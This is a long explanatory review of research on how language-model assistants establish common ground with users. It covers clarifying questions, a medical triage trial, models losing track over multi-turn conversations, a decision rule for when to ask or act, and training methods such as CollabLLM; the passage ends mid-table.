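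On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a follow-up question, a request for clarification or an acknowledgement. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9 per cent of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8 per cent. People asked for clarification in 3 per cent, and the model never did. In the English lessons, however, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers. The average gap is also partly due to a strict definition. A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it contained nothing else, so "I understand" followed by four sentences of advice did not count.

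Frequency alone reveals little about whether the model asks at the right moment, so Shaikh and colleagues also computed Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of messages on which the person and the model agree on whether to use an act and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. Averaged over the three collections, κ was about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and practically zero for clarification. For comparison, two people choosing independently in the emotional support conversations reached only about 0.38.

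Preference training appears to be part of the cause. The researchers trained an open model in stages and repeated the test at ten points in each stage. Instruction tuning had no clear effect on agreement with people, but agreement on all three acts fell as preference training went on. In the preference data, 18.4 per cent of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 13.8 per cent of the preferred ones. That difference makes sense if raters judge one reply at a time, because a question, unlike an answer, becomes useful only a turn later.

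When GPT-3.5 was told to ask more questions, follow-ups in the emotional support conversations rose to 42.3 per cent of messages, about one and a half times the rate among people. Shaikh and colleagues describe the gain in agreement with people as minimal, which seems harsh for follow-ups, where κ more than doubled from 0.12 to 0.26. For clarification, however, the prompted model agreed with people slightly less than chance would predict.

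These were simulated turns in other people's conversations. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real use from ChatGPT models and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking restaurants, in which a person played the assistant.

They report that models were three times less likely than their users to ask for clarification (2 per cent of turns against 6 per cent) and about sixteen times less likely to follow up. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 per cent of turns, so the clarification result is weaker than it sounds, although a booking leaves less to clarify than an open request does. The evidence on follow-ups is stronger, because users of the human assistants followed up only 1.7 times as often as their assistants did, compared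 with 15.6 times for users of the models.

Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, while human assistants did so in 5 per cent. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with a model and in 3 per cent with a person. In a further 10.7 per cent of sessions in the ChatGPT logs, the user was starting over on something they had tried within the previous half hour.

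Trouble also tended to continue. In the ChatGPT logs the chance that a user's opening message was an attempt to fix a problem was 12 per cent, but after one such message the chance that the next would be another was 30 per cent. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, or some requests may simply be hard or impossible for the model and produce complaint after complaint. The logs can't separate these explanations. (Conversations in which the task itself emerges over several turns bring failures of their own.)

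The same researchers built Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages, to test whether a model asks a question when one is needed and answers directly otherwise. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini, averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from random choice. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and about 2 per cent when one was. A small Llama model instructed to ask only when a separate program predicted trouble scored 54 per cent.

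Some of the benchmark's verdicts are debatable. "I need to remove a heart" clearly calls for a question, but many people who type "What causes tailbone pain?" probably want an answer. The researchers chose the messages with a program that predicted how the user would continue from the opening message alone. The program did only modestly better than chance, though the researchers kept only the cases it got right. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before. Developers can train assistants to ask more, and some newer products, such as Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, ask the user clarifying questions before they begin.

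Practitioners describe the same imbalance. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other specialists at large technology companies. They use "weak collaboration" for back-and-forth exchanges in which the user still has to work out what went wrong and fix it. Some teams reduce this burden by having the system restate its assumptions before it starts, in effect asking it for the evidence that Ben gave Ana unprompted.

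### A puzzle for two

Counting a model's questions and acknowledgements shows whether it behaves as people do when they establish common ground, but the two sides may still misunderstand each other. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) therefore used a task that pairs can complete only if they understand each other. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four tiles. The other, the Worker, has 24 similar-looking tiles and must rebuild the pattern from the Helper's instructions. The same four tiles appear in different arrangements across four puzzles, so a pair can agree on names for them.

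Forty people worked by text with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received pictures of the Worker's progress. Earlier experiments with pairs of people had led to the expectation that partners would shorten their descriptions as they went and that, if they lost the shared view, they would compensate by talking more, checking more often and correcting more misunderstandings.

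Pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 built the right pattern more often when they had a shared view of the board, as human pairs do. But they did not become more accurate over the four puzzles, and without the shared view they asked for clarification less and made fewer repairs, even though they needed more of both. Part of the reason is visible in the logs. One participant, unable to show the model the board, placed a tile and asked "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the progress and went on to the next instruction instead of describing the tile again.

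Corrections didn't last either. A participant told the model to rotate a cream tile by 90 degrees, and in the next puzzle the model placed the tile the old way and needed the same correction. People soon said "the checkerboard", while the model went on writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". Participants did most of the adapting. They picked up the tile numbers that the model used internally and began to write "put ID0 on 0,0". Siri's users had similarly cut their requests down to keywords.

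The study tested a single model with ten people in each combination of role and view, so it can't show how common these failures are. Poelitz and colleagues limit their findings to GPT-4.1 and to their prompts and interface. They also compared their human-AI pairs with published results on human pairs, some of whom spoke instead of typing, rather than with people doing the same task in the same chat window.

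### The Oxford medical trial

In a randomised trial from Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether assistants help people decide what to do about medical symptoms (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten scenarios each. Each scenario was written in the second person and described symptoms, daily life and medical history, with more detail than the case required. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice.

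Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants in three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ through a chat window. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers per group between late August and mid-October 2024.

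When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, significantly less often than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All groups did about equally badly at choosing the level of care, with 43 per cent correct overall.

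The conversations show where the knowledge went missing.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Between the top two rows, some facts did not reach the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

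The principle of least collaborative effort predicts this. People start with a rough version because they expect the listener to ask for the rest. That works with doctors, who interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter. But a participant who types two symptoms and gets a full page of advice has no sign that anything was missing.

The lower two rows show that some suggestions were lost between the conversation and the participants' answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, so they picked from the models' suggestions hardly better than chance. Nothing in the exchange required participants to say what they had understood, so nobody could notice that they had missed the important suggestion.

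The models also made mistakes. When two participants described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency line. Better grounding would help with the phone number error, since the model could have asked where the user was, but not with the inconsistent advice about the bleed.

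Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours whoever lists more, and participants listed few. They were also imagining an illness rather than feeling one. Neither problem explains why people using a model did worse than people using a search engine, because the control group faced the same scenarios and scoring.

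The tests that developers usually rely on revealed none of this. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, although some scenarios had few exam questions (tinnitus had six), which makes a correlation harder to detect.

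Simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people would do. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas real people varied. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did in it. A likely reason is that a language model playing a patient reports the symptoms more completely than a person who doesn't know which ones matter.

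Newer models know far more medicine than the 2024 models in the trial, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem in naming conditions, so greater knowledge alone wouldn't remove it. Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer models would narrow the gap or widen it. The most direct evidence should come from a Chinese trial that compares laypeople using DeepSeek with laypeople using a search engine. According to the trial directory Syfrah, it began in April 2025 and aimed to enroll 6,360 participants. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists it as completed.

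Most other evidence on newer systems comes from tests without patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases in 16 variations each. The service recommended too little care in 52 per cent of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but advised patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within a day or two. In borderline cases, its recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. So a newer system can still give the wrong advice when it has the whole case, but this test doesn't show whether users now communicate their symptoms successfully.

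Researchers still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (November 2026) evaluates triage tools that ask follow-up questions, as Bean and colleagues said patient-facing systems would need to do. But a language model answers those questions in place of the human participants, whose behaviour had caused most of the problems.

### Whether a model can share common ground

A sceptic can accept these results and still object to calling what is missing "common ground". In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) base the term on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's idea of presupposition, in which a speaker takes certain things for granted and assumes that the audience does too. That requires beliefs about what other people believe. If a language model has no beliefs about the user, the conversation has a transcript and the user's assumptions, but no mutual beliefs. Brennan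 made this distinction in 1998, using "common ground" only for people and "shared context" for computers. In their study of real logs, Shaikh and colleagues likewise say that their terms describe how an interaction goes and don't imply that models understand anything.

The usual reply, which defenders of the teammate idea also give, is that only behaviour matters. If the assistant asks about stock before it mentions a date, the customer gets a truthful letter regardless of what happens inside the model. People can't inspect each other's beliefs either. Alan's only evidence of Barbara's understanding was what she said and did.

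This reply is right about what users need, but it depends on which behaviour we look at. "I understand" is easy to produce and proves little. In the chat logs, assistants gave more acknowledgements than people did, yet users kept having to correct them. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a model can repeat its partner's words without sharing a plan. The cream tile example is a better test. The model confirmed where it had put the tile, accepted the correction, and made the same mistake in the next puzzle. If an assistant kept such corrections, applied them in situations nobody had mentioned, and noticed when a fact was missing, it would do everything that common ground does for two people working together. A sceptic could still deny that the assistant had beliefs, but could no longer predict any failure on that basis.

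The objection does draw attention to the user's half of common ground, which consists of real beliefs that can be wrong. When an experienced doctor hears two symptoms and gives advice without asking more questions, the patient can reasonably infer that two symptoms were enough. Users make the same inference with an assistant, where it doesn't hold. One participant in the Oxford trial explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", though the model may well have been missing half the symptoms.

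## Losing the thread over several turns

Participants in the Oxford trial often began with part of the story and added symptoms later. Their opening messages were underspecified, meaning they left out information needed to do the task as the user wanted. Later turns can supply the rest, but Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that language models do much worse when a task arrives in pieces than when they get the same information in a single message. Users often leave something out. In a study the paper cites, people hired to pass on complete instructions through a chat window revealed all of the information only 34 per cent of the time.

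### One instruction in five pieces

Laban and Hayashi took 600 instructions from established tests, which models normally receive whole, and split each into pieces. In one, a school maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The task is to work out how long he needs. Eight melt every hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 after 5 hours.

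In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The next three messages add that he is preparing for a fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that he wants 60. The fifth message mentions the melting. An assistant that answers after the fourth message will say 3 hours, which is correct given what it has been told. After the fifth, it should solve the problem again from the start. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, and that the answer is 4.2 hours. This is still wrong, because more snowballs melt while Jay replaces the first 24.

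A small model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and rewording it. Nobody told the assistant that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the assistant answered correctly or the user ran out of pieces, so on tasks with a right answer, an assistant could guess wrong several times and still get full marks.

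The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software, solving maths problems, describing a table in a sentence, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. The researchers tested 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and ran every instruction ten times in each form, which came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. As a control, they gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list.

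### Less able or less reliable

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and the average drop was 39 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.4 to 68.1 on Python functions and from 97.8 to 36.3 on software commands. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, lost about as much as the others. With the bulleted list, however, models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance. Cutting up and rewording the instructions therefore did little harm, and most of the loss came from spreading them over several turns.

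An average can fall because a model has become worse at the task or because its results vary more. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi compared the ten runs of each instruction. If each run i gets a score Sᵢ between 0 and 100, and there are N runs, they define:

- average performance as the sum of all Sᵢ divided by N;
- aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly what the model achieves when a run goes well;
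- unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

Suppose an assistant writes the shop's letter ten times from one complete request and ten more times from the same details spread over several turns. An editor scores all twenty letters (the numbers are made up).

| | Scores, best to worst | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 80, 80, 80 | 87 | 90 | 10 |
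| Several turns | 90, 90, 80, 70, 60, 60, 50, 40, 20, 20 | 58 | 90 | 70 |

The average quality of the letters has fallen by a third, although the best ones are as good as before. That helps the shop little, because it sends a single letter rather than picking the best of ten.

In the experiment, aptitude fell by 16 per cent while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models mainly become less reliable and lose only a little of their ability.

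The contrast comes partly from how aptitude and unreliability are measured. In four of the six tasks an answer is either right or wrong, so each run scores 100 or 0. A model that used to succeed in all ten runs and now succeeds in two still has an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability has risen from 0 to 100. Few people would say that such a model had kept its ability. The main result still holds for users, who get one run at a time. A model that handles a complete request well may fail at the same task in an ordinary conversation.

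### Why models get lost

Laban and Hayashi examined the conversations and propose four causes. One is that models answer too early. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations in which the first full answer came in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Another is that models rely on their earlier answers, including the wrong ones. On the four tasks where the researchers compared lengths, final answers after several turns tended to be 20 to 300 per cent longer than answers to a complete instruction. Even correct Python programs were 27 per cent longer, probably because the models kept adding to old code when they should have replaced it.

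Models also make less use of information from the middle of a conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20 per cent of citations went to documents the user had just supplied, and 8 per cent went to documents from the second turn. Finally, models write too much. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50 per cent higher than those with the longest, perhaps because long replies contain more guesses, which the model may later mistake for something the user said.

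These are only correlations. A model may wait longer, or write less, on some problems than on others, and that alone could affect its scores. A translation task provides stronger evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a German document two sentences at a time and had to translate everything so far, and they did as well as when they received the whole document at once. A new sentence leaves the translation of the earlier ones mostly intact, whereas the melting changes the entire answer to the snowball problem. Models seem to get lost when late information should make them discard something they have already written. The number of pieces matters much less, since the same two models became unreliable even when an instruction was split into just two.

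Repeating the instructions helped somewhat. On four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 when it received complete instructions and 59.1 when it received them in pieces. When the simulated user repeated all the earlier pieces along with each new one, the score rose to 65.3. With one full restatement at the end, the score was 76.6.

The researchers also tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less probable token. When the instructions were complete from the start, setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When they were given in pieces over several turns, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's did not fall. Some randomness remains even at zero, and one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

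### Is information missing?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reject the idea that models are simply unreliable. In their view, a model trained to be helpful has good reason to guess what a typical user wants and offer a provisional answer. A person who reads "3 hours" can object that some of the snowballs melt, but the simulated user never objects and only supplies the next piece, which the model may take as a sign that its guess was right.

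This criticism of the experiment is fair, because real users do object, as the many corrections in Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues' chat logs show. But the simulated user is also unusually cooperative. It states its goal in the first message, never changes its mind and always supplies every necessary fact before the end. Laban and Hayashi therefore expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones.

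Liu and colleagues go further and argue that no larger or better-trained model could close the gap. They split the probability of a response R, given the context C, into two parts, summed over everything the user might intend (I):

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

On this account, a long conversation makes the model worse at working out what the user wants, P(I | C), but not at carrying out the task once it knows, P(R | I). Users leave out information the model needs, so it falls back on what an average user would mean.

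That describes the snowball conversation well up to the fourth message. After the fifth, however, the context contains every fact in the original problem, and models do well with the same facts in a list. The difference is clearest for GPT-4o, which scored 76.6 when the user restated everything at the end of the old conversation and 90.9 when it received the same pieces as a list in a new one. The old conversation itself must therefore have lowered the score.

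Liu and colleagues' remedy suggests the same. They had a second model, the mediator, read the conversation and rewrite it as one complete request, which was all the assistant received. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, GPT-5.2 scored 48.5 when the request came in pieces and 72.6 when the mediator rewrote it. The mediator could not ask the user anything. It had only the transcript and general guidelines, which another model had written by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for a few sample tasks. Any details it added about the task must therefore have come from the transcript. One guideline was to collect the facts from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's.

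Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues accept that the model usually has the facts but fails to infer how the user wants them applied. This explanation is more convincing, but it describes a weakness in the model that training might correct. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), small open models that learned from their own conversations closed 75 to 100 per cent of the gap on the maths task.

Two of Liu and colleagues' figures also need correcting. They give GPT-5.2's average on complete instructions as 92.7, but its four task scores (83.2, 96.3, 90.2 and 94.5) average about 91. Using the corrected average, the mediator recovered a little over half of the loss. They also cite Laban and Hayashi's results as showing that models of all sizes lose a constant 60 per cent or so of their performance. In those results, models kept about 61 per cent on average, and the share varied between models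 from 50.5 to 66.1 per cent.

### The assistant's own words

If the old conversation gets in the way, the assistant's own replies are a likely cause, because each one becomes part of the context for the next. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP and, three turns later, wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to another method. With its old code in the context, the model kept a setting from the UMAP version, which caused a bug. Without the old code, it wrote the new version correctly. The paper's term for this interference from earlier replies is context pollution.

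They also tested GPT-5.2 and three open models on real conversations and had another model judge the replies. Replacing all the assistant's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries usually didn't harm the next reply and sometimes improved it. However, 36.4 per cent of the users' later messages made sense without the preceding conversation. Real users often ask a series of loosely related questions, so experiments that spread one task over every turn don't represent those conversations.

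Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how much the assistant's earlier replies affect its score when a task does arrive in pieces. They repeated Laban and Hayashi's experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Then they replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller sample, padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from a shorter context.

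Some conversations show much larger effects than the average. The researchers selected 237 conversations that had produced worse results than giving the model the complete instruction, and replaced one assistant reply at a time. In 63.7 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the outcome. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, and an unreliable model will sometimes succeed on another attempt regardless of what was changed.

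Removing the assistant's replies can also do harm. If the assistant asked whether the snowballs melt and the user answered "yes, two every 15 minutes", that answer is hard to interpret without the question. The small average effect Li and colleagues found may therefore combine benefits and harms. It suggests that deleting everything the assistant wrote is a poor general remedy, even though some replies clearly mislead the model later.

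### Searching, programming and newer models

Many assistants now search a collection of documents before they answer, but they can still lose the thread. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested this in 1.5 million simulated conversations, using ten models and 750 questions that each require several facts. When the questions arrived as a series of clues, answer quality fell by 11.7 per cent on average, even though every search used all of the user's messages so far. Unreliability rose by 47 per cent, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

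Part of this loss came from the wording. A basic keyword search found far fewer of the relevant passages when the question was phrased as conversational clues, even if all the clues came at once. But even in pairs of runs where the software found every necessary passage both times, the answers scored 11.6 points lower in the multi-turn version. For search methods that first pick out the names and key terms in a question, restating the earlier clues could bring performance back to the single-turn level.

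GPT-5.6 Luna had the best scores in both conditions but lost 5.4 points on average. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model from Google, lost only 0.7, although its results varied more from run to run. Its small loss is evidence against the idea that every model must be affected in the same way. These losses are also much smaller than the 39 per cent loss from 2025, but the tasks are different. A model giving a short factual answer has less earlier work that it might wrongly keep than one writing a program. Handa and Azad also counted the best answer in each conversation, which favours the version with more attempts.

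Programmers face a related problem when they keep adding requirements to code that already works. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 542 small Python tasks through eight turns each. After the first version, the researchers asked for seven changes, including input checks, support for more kinds of input, and caching. They reran the original tests after every turn to see whether the program still did what it had done at the start.

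By the eighth turn, between 40 and 73 per cent of tasks had lost some working behaviour, depending on the model. GPT-4o passed 90.2 per cent of the tests at first and 72.4 per cent at the end. The researchers examined 384 failures by hand and found that 55.7 per cent came from conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, while 21.1 per cent looked like forgetting. In a typical conflict, the model adds an input check so strict that it rejects values the program used to accept.

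That helps explain why reminding the models of earlier requirements did not help all of them. It did help to run the old tests after each turn and, if the new code broke something, return to the last working version and let the model try once more. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8 to 87.9. The study never gave the models all the requirements at once, so some of the decline may come from the program getting harder. Most of its six models also date from 2024 or early 2025.

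Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FronTalk*, did make that comparison, for web pages built over ten turns. Claude 4 Sonnet met 77.5 per cent of the requirements when it got them all in one message and 45.5 per cent when they came one turn at a time, where it often overwrote features it had built earlier. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did better turn by turn, meeting 75.0 per cent of the requirements, up from 57.2 per cent with a single message. The combined request averages more than 900 words and calls for a complete website in one reply, while the conversation gives the model ten replies to build it. Working in stages can help when a job is large and each message is clear in itself.

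A falling score over several turns doesn't by itself show that a model has lost the thread. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested models on series of questions that patients had asked doctors on Reddit. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. After a wrong answer, its next answer was wrong 38.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.3 per cent after a correct one. One error seems to cause the next, a possibility that the chat logs in the previous section did not rule out.

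Munnangi and Savage tested that explanation by replacing GPT-5's earlier answers with the doctors' own. If its earlier mistakes had been causing later ones, its score on the third question should have risen, but it fell to 50.0. Of the five models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 did significantly better with the doctors' answers, and by just 3.6 points. For most of the models, harder follow-up questions accounted for most or all of the decline over successive questions. A model that has trouble with one question about a complicated case will also probably have trouble with the next.

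The same caution applies to *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools during a conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent on second follow-ups. But the follow-ups are different tasks from the opening requests, and the model that grades the answers doesn't see all the evidence gathered in earlier turns. Newer models still do worse later in a conversation. Only tests that give them the same task both in a single message and over several turns can show how much of that is due to the conversation.

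### Starting a new conversation

Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and put all their requirements into the first message. After rejecting three drafts, the shop employee might open a new chat and write: "Offer a new tank and £40. The tank will be in stock on the 14th, so promise nothing earlier. Keep it short and don't grovel." The new context contains her four decisions without the false promise of a Friday delivery or the drafts she disliked. If the assistant remembers things between chats, she may also need to check that it hasn't saved the wrong date.

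Users who don't want to write the new message can ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, and copy the result. It helps to read the result first, because a summary can easily preserve the assistant's guesses alongside the user's facts. Copying one's own messages into a list takes a little longer but avoids this. When Liu and colleagues tried a plain summary of the conversation with GPT-4o-mini, the average score rose only from 53.6 to 54.7, whereas the mediator's guided rewriting raised it to 73.9.

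Starting again is more awkward with a long program or report, because the user usually wants to keep most of the work. She can paste the latest version and the full list of requirements into a new conversation, but any wrong assumption in that version comes with it. For programs, running tests after each turn, as Ma and colleagues did, protects the work better, because it shows what a change has broken while the last working version is still available.

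Restating the task also gives the user back some of the work that a conversation was supposed to save. This suits the employee, who knows exactly what the letter should say by the third draft. But a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter can't write a complete request unless somebody asks the right questions first.

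## Who should take the initiative: asking, answering or acting

Whether an assistant asks such questions depends on who has the initiative, or control over what happens next in an exchange. In mixed initiative, the person and the system can each take control where it helps, by asking, proposing, deciding or acting. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out a rule for when the system should act, ask, or leave the user alone.

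### A rule for acting and asking

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that could add meetings to people's calendars as they read email in Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 earlier messages estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

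The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. For acting, that is p times the value of acting when the user wants it, plus (1 − p) times the value of acting when the user doesn't. The same sum gives the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing. Suppose the values are these (the numbers are made up):

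| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Doing nothing is then worth 1 − 0.8p, asking 0.7 + 0.1p, and acting p. LookOut should stay silent when p is below 1/3, ask when it is between 1/3 and 7/9, and act when it is higher. The threshold for acting rises when someone is deep in other work, because an unwanted calendar window is worse for them, and falls when someone is in a rush, because they lose more if no help comes.

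A person who types a request to a chat assistant clearly wants something, so doing nothing is no longer an option, and the uncertainty is about what the person wants. Suppose the shop employee asks for a letter offering a new tank but doesn't say when the tank will be in stock. A letter that is right the first time is worth 10 to her, and one with a mistake she has to find and have corrected is worth 4. If the assistant asks her for the date first, the letter will be right, but answering takes some of her time, so the result is worth 9.

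If the assistant guesses right with probability p, writing the letter at once has an expected value of 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p, points. Asking is worth 9 points, so it is better when p is below 5/6. An assistant that would guess right four times out of five should therefore still ask, because the employee loses six points from a wrong guess and only one from a question.

If the question costs c points instead of one, the threshold becomes 1 − c/6:

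| Cost of the question | Asking pays when the chance of guessing right is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 6 or more | never |

A question might lose three points if the employee has gone to lunch and returns to find it where she expected a letter. If it lost six points, the question would bother her at least as much as a certain mistake. Higher stakes favour asking. If the letter goes out unread and a false date is worth −20 to the shop, a wrong guess loses 30 points, and a question that loses one point is worthwhile unless the assistant is at least 97 per cent sure.

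The example also assumes that the answer removes all uncertainty, which few answers do. A question that raises the chance of getting the letter right from p to q gains 6(q − p) points. Asking when the tank will arrive might raise the chance from 50 to 95 per cent, a gain of 2.7 points. Asking which tone she would like might raise it only to 55 per cent, and that gain of 0.3 is less than the one point of her time the question would take.

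### Why assistants answer at once

Ordinary preference training leaves out most of this calculation, because raters judge a question before seeing what it leads to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters therefore prefer complete answers that assume too much. This would fit the preference data that Shaikh and colleagues examined.

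Zhang and colleagues addressed this by judging a clarifying question by the answers it led to. Simulated users answered each question, the model replied again, and the training favoured whichever first response, a question or a direct answer, gave the most users the answer they wanted. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. On F1, a measure that penalises both missing answers and wrong ones, three small models trained this way scored 4 to 5 per cent higher than when trained on standard preferences. In a further experiment, the method brought a 3 per cent improvement in decisions about whether to ask. The tests used questions with answers a few words long, so the gains might differ for tasks such as writing a letter or a program.

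### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, applied the same idea to longer work. They score a reply by its multiturn-aware reward, the expected value of the whole conversation given that reply:

reward of a reply = E[ R(whole conversation) | conversation so far, including the reply ]

R(conversation) = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

The task score compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct solution to a maths problem. The second term penalises length, counted in tokens, because the user has to read or write all of it. With the λ used for programming, a conversation of 2,000 tokens incurs the maximum penalty of 1. Another language model rates interactivity, or how well the assistant engages with the user, on a scale from 0 to 1.

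The researchers simulated how a conversation might continue after different replies. At each turn, GPT-4o wrote several possible replies. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and continued the conversation from each reply for up to two more turns. The researchers repeated this three times and averaged the rewards. For training, they labeled the best reply as preferred and a worse one as rejected, then continued the conversation from the best reply.

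They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on these conversations. One version learned to imitate the preferred replies. Others used direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more probable than rejected ones without a separate reward model. In the last stage, the model wrote its own replies and learned from their simulated consequences.

In one example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote one that also made everything lower case and removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. CollabLLM first asked which method of splitting the user wanted and how to handle errors. A language model that judged the helpfulness of a single reply gave a higher score to the one with the unrequested extras, whereas the multiturn-aware reward was higher for the questions.

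The reported gain on task measures averages 18.5 per cent across three kinds of simulated conversation, compared with the same small model prompted to ask questions.

| Task and measure | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to a target article | 35.0 | 36.8 | 5% |
| Programming: share of code that passes the tests | 11.0% | 13.0% | 18% |
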